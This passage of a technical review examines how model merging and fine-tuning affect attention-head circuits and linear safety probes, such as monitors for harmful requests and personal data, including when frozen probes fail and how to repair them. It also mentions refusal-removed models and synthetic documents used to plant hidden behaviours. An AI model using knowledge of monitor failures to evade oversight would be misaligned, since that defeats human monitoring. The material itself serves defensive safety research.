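| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merges refused nearly as many jailbreaks as the refusal parent did, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly, so testing only refusals would have missed the poor grading.

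Random guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models probably failed to give any grade on most prompts. As with the pronoun test in Cao and colleagues' merges, the information may have remained after the behaviour was lost, but Choudhary and colleagues did not refit a probe to check.

The two tasks are described as complementary, but they also compete. Given a harmful medical prompt, one parent model gives a number and the other refuses, and a single reply can hardly do both. In the small-transformer theory of task vectors, no mixing strength works for two contradictory tasks, and these two may be close to contradictory.

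### Why refusal won

The two task vectors are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. In each layer, the refusal vector is four to five times as long as the grading vector, with lengths of 0.84 to 1.41 and 0.20 to 0.35 respectively. The refusal parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger vector overwrote the smaller one. This is plausible for TIES and DARE-TIES, which resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in favor of the refusal parent, whose changes were larger.

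It is less convincing for linear averaging, which halves both vectors whatever their length. Half of the grading vector may be too weak to make the model give grades, even with no second parent involved, while half of the much longer refusal vector may still be enough to make it refuse. The obvious control is the base model plus half of the grading vector:

$$\theta_0+\tfrac12\,\tau_{\text{grading}}$$

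If this model also scored about 13%, dilution would explain the loss, and the refusal parent would have overwritten nothing. Choudhary and colleagues do not report this control.

Retraining the refusal parent on 9,000 examples, to match the grading parent, reduced the share of its weights that had changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. If the refusal vector had been crowding out the grading vector, grading should have improved. In the linear merge, grading accuracy instead fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and refusal dropped to 58.8%. The TIES merge still graded almost nothing correctly. Grading improved only in the DARE-TIES merge, to 20.0%, but that model refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks, about the same as the base model.

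Choudhary and colleagues interpret the DARE-TIES reversal as support for their explanation. They note that the retrained parent also refused less often on its own (77.0%), so the run does not separate the effect of the vector's length from that of the behaviour's strength. They leave a merge with equalised vector lengths to future work.

Some task pairs would probably still interfere more than others if their vectors were the same length. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) equalised the lengths of task vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured how far each pair departed from simple addition. On code prompts, the code and safety vectors interfered about six points more than the code and mathematics vectors. On mathematics prompts, there was no difference.

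### Heads that the merged model still needs

Gemma-3-1B-IT has 104 attention heads, four in each of its 26 layers. For every model, Choudhary and colleagues searched for the smallest set of heads that keeps performance within 3% of the original. They switched off a head by replacing its output with its average output over 128 prompts. They changed the set at random and kept changes that removed more heads while staying within the 3% limit. The resulting "necessity mask" marks each head as needed or not.

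The grading parent needed 76 heads and the refusal parent needed 63; 46 heads were in both masks. The table shows how many heads of each kind the merged models still needed.

| Needed in the parents for | Heads | Linear | SLERP | TIES | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 46 | 29 (63%) | 29 (63%) | 24 (52%) | 29 (63%) |
| Grading only | 30 | 13 (43%) | 20 (67%) | 13 (43%) | 18 (60%) |
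| Refusal only | 17 | 14 (82%) | 12 (71%) | 13 (76%) | 5 (29%) |
| Neither task | 11 | 8 (73%) | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) | 8 (73%) |

Under linear merging, refusal-only heads survived at nearly twice the rate of grading-only heads. Every merged model also needed some heads that neither parent needed, which Choudhary and colleagues take as a sign that averaging reorganises the computation.

Their most important result for an audit is that the merged models still needed 49% to 65% of the grading parent's heads, although they could no longer grade. A head can therefore stay necessary after the model loses the function it served. If the safety team found a "harm-grading head" in the parent and the merged model also needed it, this would not show that the head still helped grade harm. Choudhary and colleagues do not specify which task the merged models' masks had to preserve. If it was refusal, some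 grading heads may have survived because the merged model now uses them to refuse.

The paper's own data show that the head counts are unreliable. At these small angles, MergeKit replaces SLERP with a straight-line average, so the linear and SLERP merges are practically the same model. Their scores differ by at most half a point. But one mask contains 13 of the 30 grading-only heads and the other contains 20, so the search alone can produce a difference of seven heads. The grading parent's mask also shrank from 76 heads to 62 in the matched-data run, although its scores were identical and nothing suggests that the researchers had retrained it.

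Chance could even produce the overlap between the parents. Two random sets of 76 and 63 heads, drawn from 104, would share on average

$$\frac{76\times 63}{104}\approx 46$$

heads, which is exactly the number observed. In the matched-data run, chance predicts 37 shared heads and the masks shared 36. The 73% of "neither" heads that the linear merge needed also exceeds the 63% of heads that both parents had needed. Many of these heads may be interchangeable, so that each search picks a different selection.

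Choudhary and colleagues describe each mask as one valid solution among several. So until someone repeats the search several times for each model, the gap between 43% and 82% is only weak evidence that linear merging destroys grading heads in particular. The loss of grading does not depend on the masks, but the study covers only one small model and one pair of tasks.

### How circuits vary in an unchanged model

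Larger circuit studies face the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) keeps the models the same and changes only the prompts, the task or the circuit-finding method. It covers six tasks, from addition to science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. Li and Subramani found circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations to activation patching that estimate every component's effect at once instead of patching components one by one. A task's circuit consisted of the components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

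Circuits varied little with the prompt but a lot with the method used to find them. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A team that used one method on the parent and another on the merge could therefore find a large change where there was none.

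The circuits were also not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text. A merged model will need such general-purpose components whatever other functions it has lost, which is another reason not to take a head's necessity as evidence that a particular function survived.

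Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but they varied so much that the median share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was only about 4%. Neither level of detail gives a stable list of parts specific to one task.

Different lists of connections can also describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction three times with fresh data. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found on rare words also worked on common ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared under most conditions recovered at least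 99% of the circuit's performance.

This suggests testing a merge by running the parent's circuit inside the merged model instead of comparing two lists. The test should keep only the connections in the circuit and replace all others. When Makou and colleagues instead kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, as most studies do, the circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 points.

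Ablation needs a baseline as well. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, from several unchanged models. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their benefit from repetition, because other components could also continue the patterns. If ablating a head in the merged model has little effect, the team should check how much effect the same ablation had in the parent before concluding that the head has lost its role.

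### What fine-tuning alone does to heads

Merging combines parent models that fine-tuning has already changed, but some circuits remain largely intact after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identifies four groups of heads in Llama-7B that track which object is in which box. The same heads also performed the task accurately in fine-tuned versions of the model. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the algorithm for a task stays stable during continued pre-training while individual components come and go.

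Heavier training changes circuits more. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared the circuits of ordinary models with those of versions trained to reason at length. After distillation (here, training on a stronger model's reasoning), the circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and all the feed-forward blocks, and gained many new heads. Direct fine-tuning on reasoning text also added many heads, most of which stayed until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward changed.

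To test whether the new heads mattered, Park and colleagues switched off five to ten of them. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 26.6% to 16.6%, a loss of three problems. In the version with 7 billion weights, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Some heads may appear new because the two circuits come from different text. Park and colleagues found each model's circuit using the opening words of that model's own style of answer.

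Merging should be more likely to disrupt new heads like these, whose role only one parent learned, than the inherited circuits that track objects in boxes.

A model can also keep a skill while its circuit changes a lot. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied models retrained to fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), which asks a model to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 90.2%, but the overlap between its 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining was 0.19. For a Llama model, the overlap was 0.09. This retraining changes the training objective, so these figures probably overstate how much ordinary fine-tuning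 changes a circuit.

### Merging component by component

Two merging methods locate the components that matter for each task before merging. If they work better than uniform averaging, that is indirect evidence that a parent model's skill depends on particular components and that protecting their weights helps preserve that skill.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, run each parent on a few unlabelled examples of its task and score every neuron by how strongly it contributes to the residual stream:

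$$\text{score}_j=\text{average of }|m_j|\times\lVert w_j\rVert$$

Here $m_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ contains its output weights. A similar score ranks the heads by how much more they contribute on this task than on others. Before merging, CASS keeps the parent's weight changes in the top-scoring components and resets the others to the base model's weights.

Each Qwen2.5-1.5B parent kept 97.5% of its performance on average after this step alone, so most of what it had learned was in the selected components. A task arithmetic merge of the four parents improved from 78.9% to 83.7% of the specialists' performance. CASS helped in 13 of the 14 combinations of model size and merging method that Li and colleagues tried on Qwen, while random masks of the same size did not help consistently. On an image model, masking neurons raised accuracy by 2.2 points and masking heads raised it by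 1.2, which suggests that a study of heads alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changed. The score measures how active a component is, so it doesn't show what would happen if that component were removed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, use a causal test. They copy the weights of one component $c$ from a fine-tuned model into the base and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's internal state comes back:

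$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ from the fine-tune})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{fine-tune})-F(\text{base})}$$

$F$ is the similarity, averaged over prompts, between the model's activation and a direction that represents following a given instruction, such as writing in capital letters. In the merge, each parent's share of a component is proportional to its $F$ for that component.

Sun and colleagues merged Llama-2-13B models for code, mathematics and instruction following in four combinations. In three of the four, their method had the highest average over six benchmarks, beating the next best by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Without IFEval, another method has a higher average in each of those three. IFEval tests instruction following, and Sun and colleagues had also used it to develop their method. In the code and instruction merge, their method scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for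 plain averaging and 35.5 for the instruction-following parent model.

The team may learn more from the experiments on a single fine-tune. Ablating a few middle-layer heads largely stopped the model from following the instruction to write in capitals. Restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of the behaviour, while restoring a set of neurons in earlier layers recovered much more. The heads apparently pass on a signal that the neurons produce.

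This offers a second explanation for Choudhary and colleagues' main result. They attribute the loss of grading to damage inside the heads that the merged model still needed, but those heads could be intact and receive a weaker signal from earlier layers. Researchers could test this by giving a merged head the input it would have received in the grading parent. If its output then matched the parent's, the damage would be in earlier layers.

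### Tracing a known circuit through a merge

Nobody appears to have traced a well-understood circuit, such as the one for induction or indirect object identification (IOI), from parent models into a merged model. The nearest studies combine circuits within one model and don't average any weights. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), the circuits for repeating and reversing a string together solved a third task with 78% accuracy, though neither could solve it alone. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the combined circuits of two arithmetic subtasks with the circuit for a task that needs both.

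Induction would be the easiest circuit to study first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes its simplest form, which needs two heads in different layers. At each position, the first head copies in information about the previous token. When the current token is A, the second head, called the induction head, attends to a position that follows an earlier A and copies the token there. Merging could break this circuit without damaging either head much, if the information from the first head no longer matched what the second head responds to.

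*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a test that researchers can run unchanged on a model before and after fine-tuning. They feed the model $T=50$ random tokens, followed by the same 50 tokens again. With positions numbered from 0 and $A_{i,j}$ for the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, a head's induction score is

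$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=T}^{2T-2}A_{i,\,i-T+1}$$

The prefix-matching score is measured on a sequence whose second half repeats the first. It is the average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and a score near 1 indicates a clear induction head. To study a merge, researchers would compute the scores in the base model, both parents and the merged model. They would then ablate the highest-scoring heads in each model and compare how much worse it predicts the repeated half.

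Induction would probably survive a merge of lightly fine-tuned models, because both parents inherit it and averaging barely changes its queries and keys. Indirect object identification (IOI) would be a harder test because it needs more steps. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and a second group writes a signal that stops the final "mover" heads from attending to the repeated name, so they copy "Mary". A researcher could patch each stage separately to find where a merged model first differs from its parents. A circuit that only one parent had learned would be the most informative case for the safety team.

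## Probes trained before and after a weight change

Probes are easier to test than circuits, and researchers have run thousands of tests of how well probes work after a model's weights change. Some refitted the probe to the changed model to find out whether the information was still there, while others kept the original probe frozen to find out whether it still worked as a monitor.

Most of these tests measure AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ be a probe's AUROC on the model it came from, $A_{\text{frozen}}$ its AUROC on the changed model, and $A_{\text{refit}}$ the AUROC of a new probe on the changed model. Then

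$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{frozen}}=\big(A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{refit}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{refit}}-A_{\text{frozen}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains with a new probe, and the second is the loss that retraining would recover. Suppose the weapons probe scores 0.95 on the parent and 0.80 on the merge, and a new probe trained on the merge scores 0.94. The team can then recover 0.14 of the 0.15 lost by retraining on labelled examples. If the new probe also scored 0.80, retraining a linear probe on that layer would not help. Researchers who train only new probes measure the first bracket, and those who test only frozen probes measure the sum of both.

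### Grammar probes on merges of two parents

In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis merged the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model with either the Math or the Coder model from the same family, using linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. They then trained separate linear probes on the last layer of each merged model, each parent and the base model, for more than 160 tasks covering morphology (word structure), syntax (sentence structure), semantics, reasoning and discourse.

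New probes read morphology and syntax better in nearly all the Instruct and Math merges than in either parent. The gains were smaller with the Coder model. On general benchmarks, however, the merges mostly scored between their parents. They did worse than both parents on hard mathematics problems, and the TIES and DARE-TIES merges often did so on other benchmarks too. Probe results for morphology and syntax correlated most strongly with benchmark scores, but only at 0.14 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation, so benchmark scores are a poor predictor of what a probe can find.

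A probe can read grammar more accurately from a merged model than from either parent. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that merging combines complementary knowledge, but averaging out noise could have the same effect. Suppose two parents represent a grammatical property along the same direction, with the means of the two classes 2 apart and random scatter of standard deviation 1 within each class. A probe on either parent classifies 84% of examples correctly. If the merge's activations are close to the average of the parents', as Cross-Task Linearity suggests, the means stay 2 apart. If the scatter is also independent between the parents, its standard deviation would fall to 0.71 and accuracy would rise to 92%. Models fine-tuned from the same base share much of their scatter, so the real gain should be smaller.

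The result provides little evidence about features that only one parent learned. The base model already represents grammar, and both parents inherit that representation, so weight averaging should harm grammatical features least. Sigrist and Waldis also did not apply a parent's probe to a merge, so they measured only the first bracket.

They also found that merging methods differed less in probe results than in benchmark scores. In *FroM* (2025), TIES and DARE merges of all three models (Instruct, Math and Coder) scored close to zero and produced only garbled text. Training new probes on those merges would show whether a model can lose the ability to write sentences and still represent their structure.

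### Frozen probes after an adapter merge

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes far more widely, though only on single fine-tunes. The two starting models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on them for four monitoring tasks:

- harmful requests
- personal data in the text
- high-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts
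- "refusal-compliance", which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe

Each probe read the final token of a prompt in chat format, at one of six layers. Duan trained every probe five times on different samples and then froze it.

Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Six came from three LoRA adapters, each tested both attached to the base and merged into it. The adapters were trained for general instructions, for safety, and for rewriting text to remove personal data. The last update was a safety adapter trained on a quantised base with QLoRA. Each combination of model, task, update, layer and training sample is a cell, and 2,520 cells had results. A "large drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUROC ends below 0.70.

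| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.90% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

As one would expect, merging an adapter had practically the same effect as attaching it. The median difference between matched cells was zero, and almost exactly the same cells failed.

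These are adapter merges with no second parent model, so the 43% measures how one full-strength fine-tune affects a probe. A merge of several parents may do more or less damage.

The frequency of large drops depended heavily on the monitoring task. Across all twelve updates, they occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These averages include the quantised models, which had almost no large drops. Duan's totals imply that at least 82% of the personal-data cells for updates with an adapter had a large drop. Duan suggests that such a narrow property may lie along directions that fine-tuning moves easily. Part of the training also targeted personal data directly. But the safety adapters retrained refusal and the refusal-compliance probes hardly degraded, so retraining a behaviour does not always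 degrade the probe for it.

The 1,680 fine-tuning cells cover only two models, with four adapters each, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. Many cells share a model and an adapter and differ only in the layer or the training sample, and the attached and merged versions are near copies. Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds and got similar losses, so at least that result does not depend on one unlucky run.

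In 42 of the cells, Duan also retrained the probes on the updated models. The median retrained probe recovered 98.1% of the lost performance, so nearly all the loss was in the second bracket. The fine-tuned models still separated the two classes, but along a direction the old probes no longer matched well.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Checking every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict failures from information available beforehand. The inputs included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the original model, the distance between the two classes and the spread within each class. Duan compared the predictions with simple averages over earlier cells, such as the average loss for the same task and layer.

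For an update family missing from its training data, the predictor's ranking of cells had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. The figures were 0.67 and 0.62 for a new monitoring task, and 0.67 and 0.64 for a new model, where the gain was smaller than the margin Duan had set in advance. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, using the predictor to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods did.

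The result for new families may be too favourable because attached and merged adapters count as separate families. A predictor trained without merged adapters was still trained on the same adapters in attached form. None of the training data came from merges of several parents. The safety team could use such a ranking to decide which probes to check first on a merge, but would still have to check them.

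### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan's least demanding repair leaves the probe alone and moves the new model's activations back towards the old model's. It uses a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts run through both models, similar to the one that could carry a merge's activations to a parent's autoencoder. In a separate grid of 216 cells, the map repaired all 111 that had lost enough AUROC to need it. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the map restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes perform much worse, so the repair depended on correctly pairing the two models' activations.

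The team could try this on a merge now, because they have the parent model and the method needs no labels, but it is less certain to work there. A map can reverse a rotation or a shift, and it can enlarge a feature that merging has shrunk. But if the merge has halved the distance between harmful and harmless texts without reducing the scatter within each group, a map that doubles the distance also doubles the scatter, and the two groups overlap as much as they did before the map was applied.

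The texts used to fit the map also matter. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes maps between base and chat models from four families. With a map fitted on general text, a probe for correct answers on ARC, a set of science questions, transferred poorly into base models. When the researchers included prompts from the tasks, probes for sentiment and for answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, transferred in every direction. A team monitoring discussion of weapons should therefore include texts about weapons when it fits the map, rather than rely on a random sample of web pages.

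Another way is to build probes that do not depend on the model's coordinates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by its angles to a fixed list of anchor texts $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

$$R(x)=\big[\angle(h(x),h(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\angle(h(x),h(a_k))\big]$$

Here $h$ concatenates the activations from all layers. If a weight change rotates every activation in the same way, the angles stay the same, so the probe's score does too. To use the probe on a new model, one runs that model once on the anchor texts, without labels. Bakker and Louizos moved such probes between separate models, which is much harder than moving them from a parent to a merge. For detecting unsafe replies on the BeaverTails dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 on a probe's own model to 0.864 on others. On Toxic-chat, it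 fell from 0.875 to 0.836. They found that anchored probes also hold up better than standard ones after model updates, but transfer sometimes failed even where a newly trained probe detected the property well.

Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations. They report that such probes are invariant to affine changes of the activation space (a linear map plus a shift). Nobody seems to have tried either method on a merged model.

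### Probes that survive a rotation

A direction can also rotate a long way without harming the probe's performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled using 800,000 examples prepared with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Both are ordinary fine-tunes, not merges.

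Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. Each probe was always tested on kinds of prompt left out of its training data. The table gives the angles between the "safety direction" in the base and the same direction in the successor. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

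| Base model | AUROC on the base | On the distilled model | Angle | On the chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The largest loss was 0.011, and several probes did better on the successor. On a second set of prompts from OR-Bench, which the probes had never seen, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Distillation turned the safety direction about as much as it turned 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How".

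To compare rotation with performance, Tsatsos converted AUROC into the separation $d'$, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by their scatter. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with equal scatter, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, a frozen probe should keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation that the successor offers. At 30 degrees that is 87%, so even in theory a rotation of this size costs little. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, or 6 to 16 points more than the angles predict. Part of the rotation probably lies in directions that the probe does not read.

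In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor scored higher than the original probe did on the base. When scores are converted into separation, the new probe on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B achieved about 30% more than the original probe on the base. The original probe, frozen and applied to the chat version, achieved about 88% of the new probe's separation, which was still more than it had achieved on the base.

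Post-training has often made properties easier to find in other work too. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), new probes for true and false statements made fewer errors on the post-trained OLMo-3 models than on the base, at every number of labelled examples tested. A frozen probe can therefore look stable even when it fits the post-trained model less well, because the property has become easier to find.

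A less encouraging possibility is that a probe survives because it mostly detects alarming words. Fine-tuning does not change the words of a prompt, so such a probe could keep working after almost any update. On XSTest, a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728, well below the probes. On OR-Bench, it reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the probe barely beat the text classifier. When a probe survives a merge, some of its success may therefore come from wording, and a text-only baseline on the same prompts would help show how much.

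### Harm directions across base, chat and refusal-free models

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found the same pattern in three small model families and a clear exception in a fourth. The study compared each family's base model, chat version and "abliterated" version, from which the direction that controls refusal had been removed. The harm direction ran from the average of 100 harmless prompts to the average of 100 harmful ones.

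| Family | Angle, base to chat | AUROC of the base direction on the chat model | AUROC of the chat model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 |

For Gemma-3, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts when set to flag 1% of harmless ones. The chat model's own direction caught 75.1% at the same false-positive rate, so the information was still present in the chat model.

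Gemma-3 also confirms that a probe loses less separation than the angle suggests. The cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, but the two AUROC values imply that the base direction kept about 70% of the available separation. A large angle alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a probe, though in this family it did come with a serious loss.

Removing refusal had a much smaller effect. Directions from the chat models lost at most 0.003 in AUROC on the abliterated versions, although the directions had rotated by 11 to 42 degrees. A model can therefore still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it stops refusing them, so the team's harm probe may still work if a merge makes their model more compliant.

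A model's harm direction also depends on where it is measured. Llorente-Saguer compared directions taken from the content of a prompt with directions taken from the last token of the chat format, within the same chat models. The two were about 73 degrees apart, as far apart as the base and chat directions in Gemma-3. Anyone comparing a parent with a merge therefore has to measure both at the same position and in the same format, because a difference in method could look like a rotation.

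### Why the verdicts differ

Duan found large drops in over 40% of fine-tuned cells, while Tsatsos found almost none. On similar prompts, though, both found that probes usually survive fine-tuning. Duan's refusal-compliance task, which uses XSTest as Tsatsos did, was by far the most stable of the four. The large drops came mostly from Duan's other tasks, above all personal data.

Some of the difference between tasks arises because AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. The refusal-compliance probes started at a median AUROC of 0.993. By the formula for $d'$, such a probe must lose about 35% of its separation before its AUROC drops by 0.05. The personal-data probes started at 0.848 and needed to lose only 19%. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 therefore makes a strong probe look more robust than a weak one, even if fine-tuning has affected both equally. This explains only part of the difference, because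 the median loss for personal data was also far larger.

Where a probe is applied probably matters more. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training. At the positions of the text itself, probes trained on the base models worked nearly as well on the final models, with $d'$ falling by at most 0.10 in 94% of model and layer combinations. They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of the six model families, for at least one set of texts, even new probes trained on the final model performed worse at that position than base probes had on the base model.

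Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, and Llorente-Saguer also read the content of raw prompts. Duan read the final token of a prompt in chat format, just before the reply starts, where post-training has the most to change. In a small check on twelve cells, Duan's probes on the reply lost 0.082, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. Raw prompts may also hide changes that the chat format would reveal. Zhu's adapters had a much stronger effect inside an instruction template than on plain text, and the same could be true of the chat models that Tsatsos tested without their usual format.

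The choice of layer explains less. When Tsatsos checked every layer with a simpler reader, the worst loss was 0.030.

The same kind of training can have very different effects. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion weights through reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt lists named items with their assigned tasks, followed by some distracting text, and the probe, which is unrelated to safety, identifies the task assigned to one of the items. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792.

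Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half, compared with the 98% that was typical for Duan. The remaining 0.072 suggests that the training made the pairs harder for any linear probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that these numbers do not neatly separate rotation from lost information. Another of their probe measurements showed no clear trend during the same training, so the size of the remaining loss is uncertain.

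In Tsatsos's preliminary run, by contrast, reinforcement learning hardly changed the models' activations, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. The base probes changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they could not be used to test whether a probe survives real change. A team should therefore not rely on the label "reinforcement learning" or "fine-tuning" in a merge's description to judge how far its activations have moved.

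### A frozen probe on two combined updates

The closest test of a frozen probe on a merge of several parents comes from work with a different purpose. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, wanted to give models new beliefs without repeating their post-training. They trained an adapter on the base model with synthetic documents and added it to the finished chat model, a step they call grafting. With $\tau_{\text{docs}}$ for the adapter's change and $\tau_{\text{chat}}$ for the change from post-training, the result is

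$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_0+\tau_{\text{docs}}+\tau_{\text{chat}}$$

A graft is task arithmetic with two task vectors, each added with a coefficient of 1. The two updates were trained separately from the same base model, so the graft merges two parents, even though one of them is only an adapter.

Nutter and colleagues trained probes on the unmodified chat model to tell true statements from false ones. They then used them to distinguish statements about real things from statements about fictional or invented ones. For comparison, they did an ordinary fine-tune, training an adapter directly on the chat model with the same documents. The results are averages over four sets of documents, each meant to give the model a different hidden behaviour.

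| Model | AUROC on the chat model | On the graft | After direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In Qwen, the probe's performance fell about half as much on the two-parent merge as on the ordinary fine-tune. In Llama, it fell little on either. Combining separate updates therefore doesn't always reduce a probe's performance more than fine-tuning does, even when the merge doesn't halve each update as an even average would.

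The Qwen loss may reflect a change in the models' beliefs rather than a failure of the probe. The documents describe invented companies and products as if they existed, and the models became more likely to treat other invented things as real. When Nutter and colleagues asked the Qwen models directly, the gap between their belief in real and in made-up things was 87 points in the chat model, 70 in the graft and 31 after direct fine-tuning. A probe that correctly read these weaker distinctions would also score worse. Refitting would not show which explanation is right, because a new probe would read the same changed beliefs. A team using a probe as a safety monitor also has to check whether the merged model has changed its judgement of a text before blaming the probe.

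As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a frozen safety probe on an averaged, SLERP or TIES merge of several parents. Duan's materials would be enough for a first test. The safety and personal-data adapters share a base, so a researcher could merge them evenly and run the same frozen probes on the merged model and on the base with each adapter alone at half strength. If the personal-data probes did about as badly with the personal-data adapter alone as with both, the safety adapter would have added little to the probes' errors. If they did much worse with both, the researcher could refit them to see whether the merge had moved the information or weakened it.

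## Alarm thresholds of safety monitors after a model update

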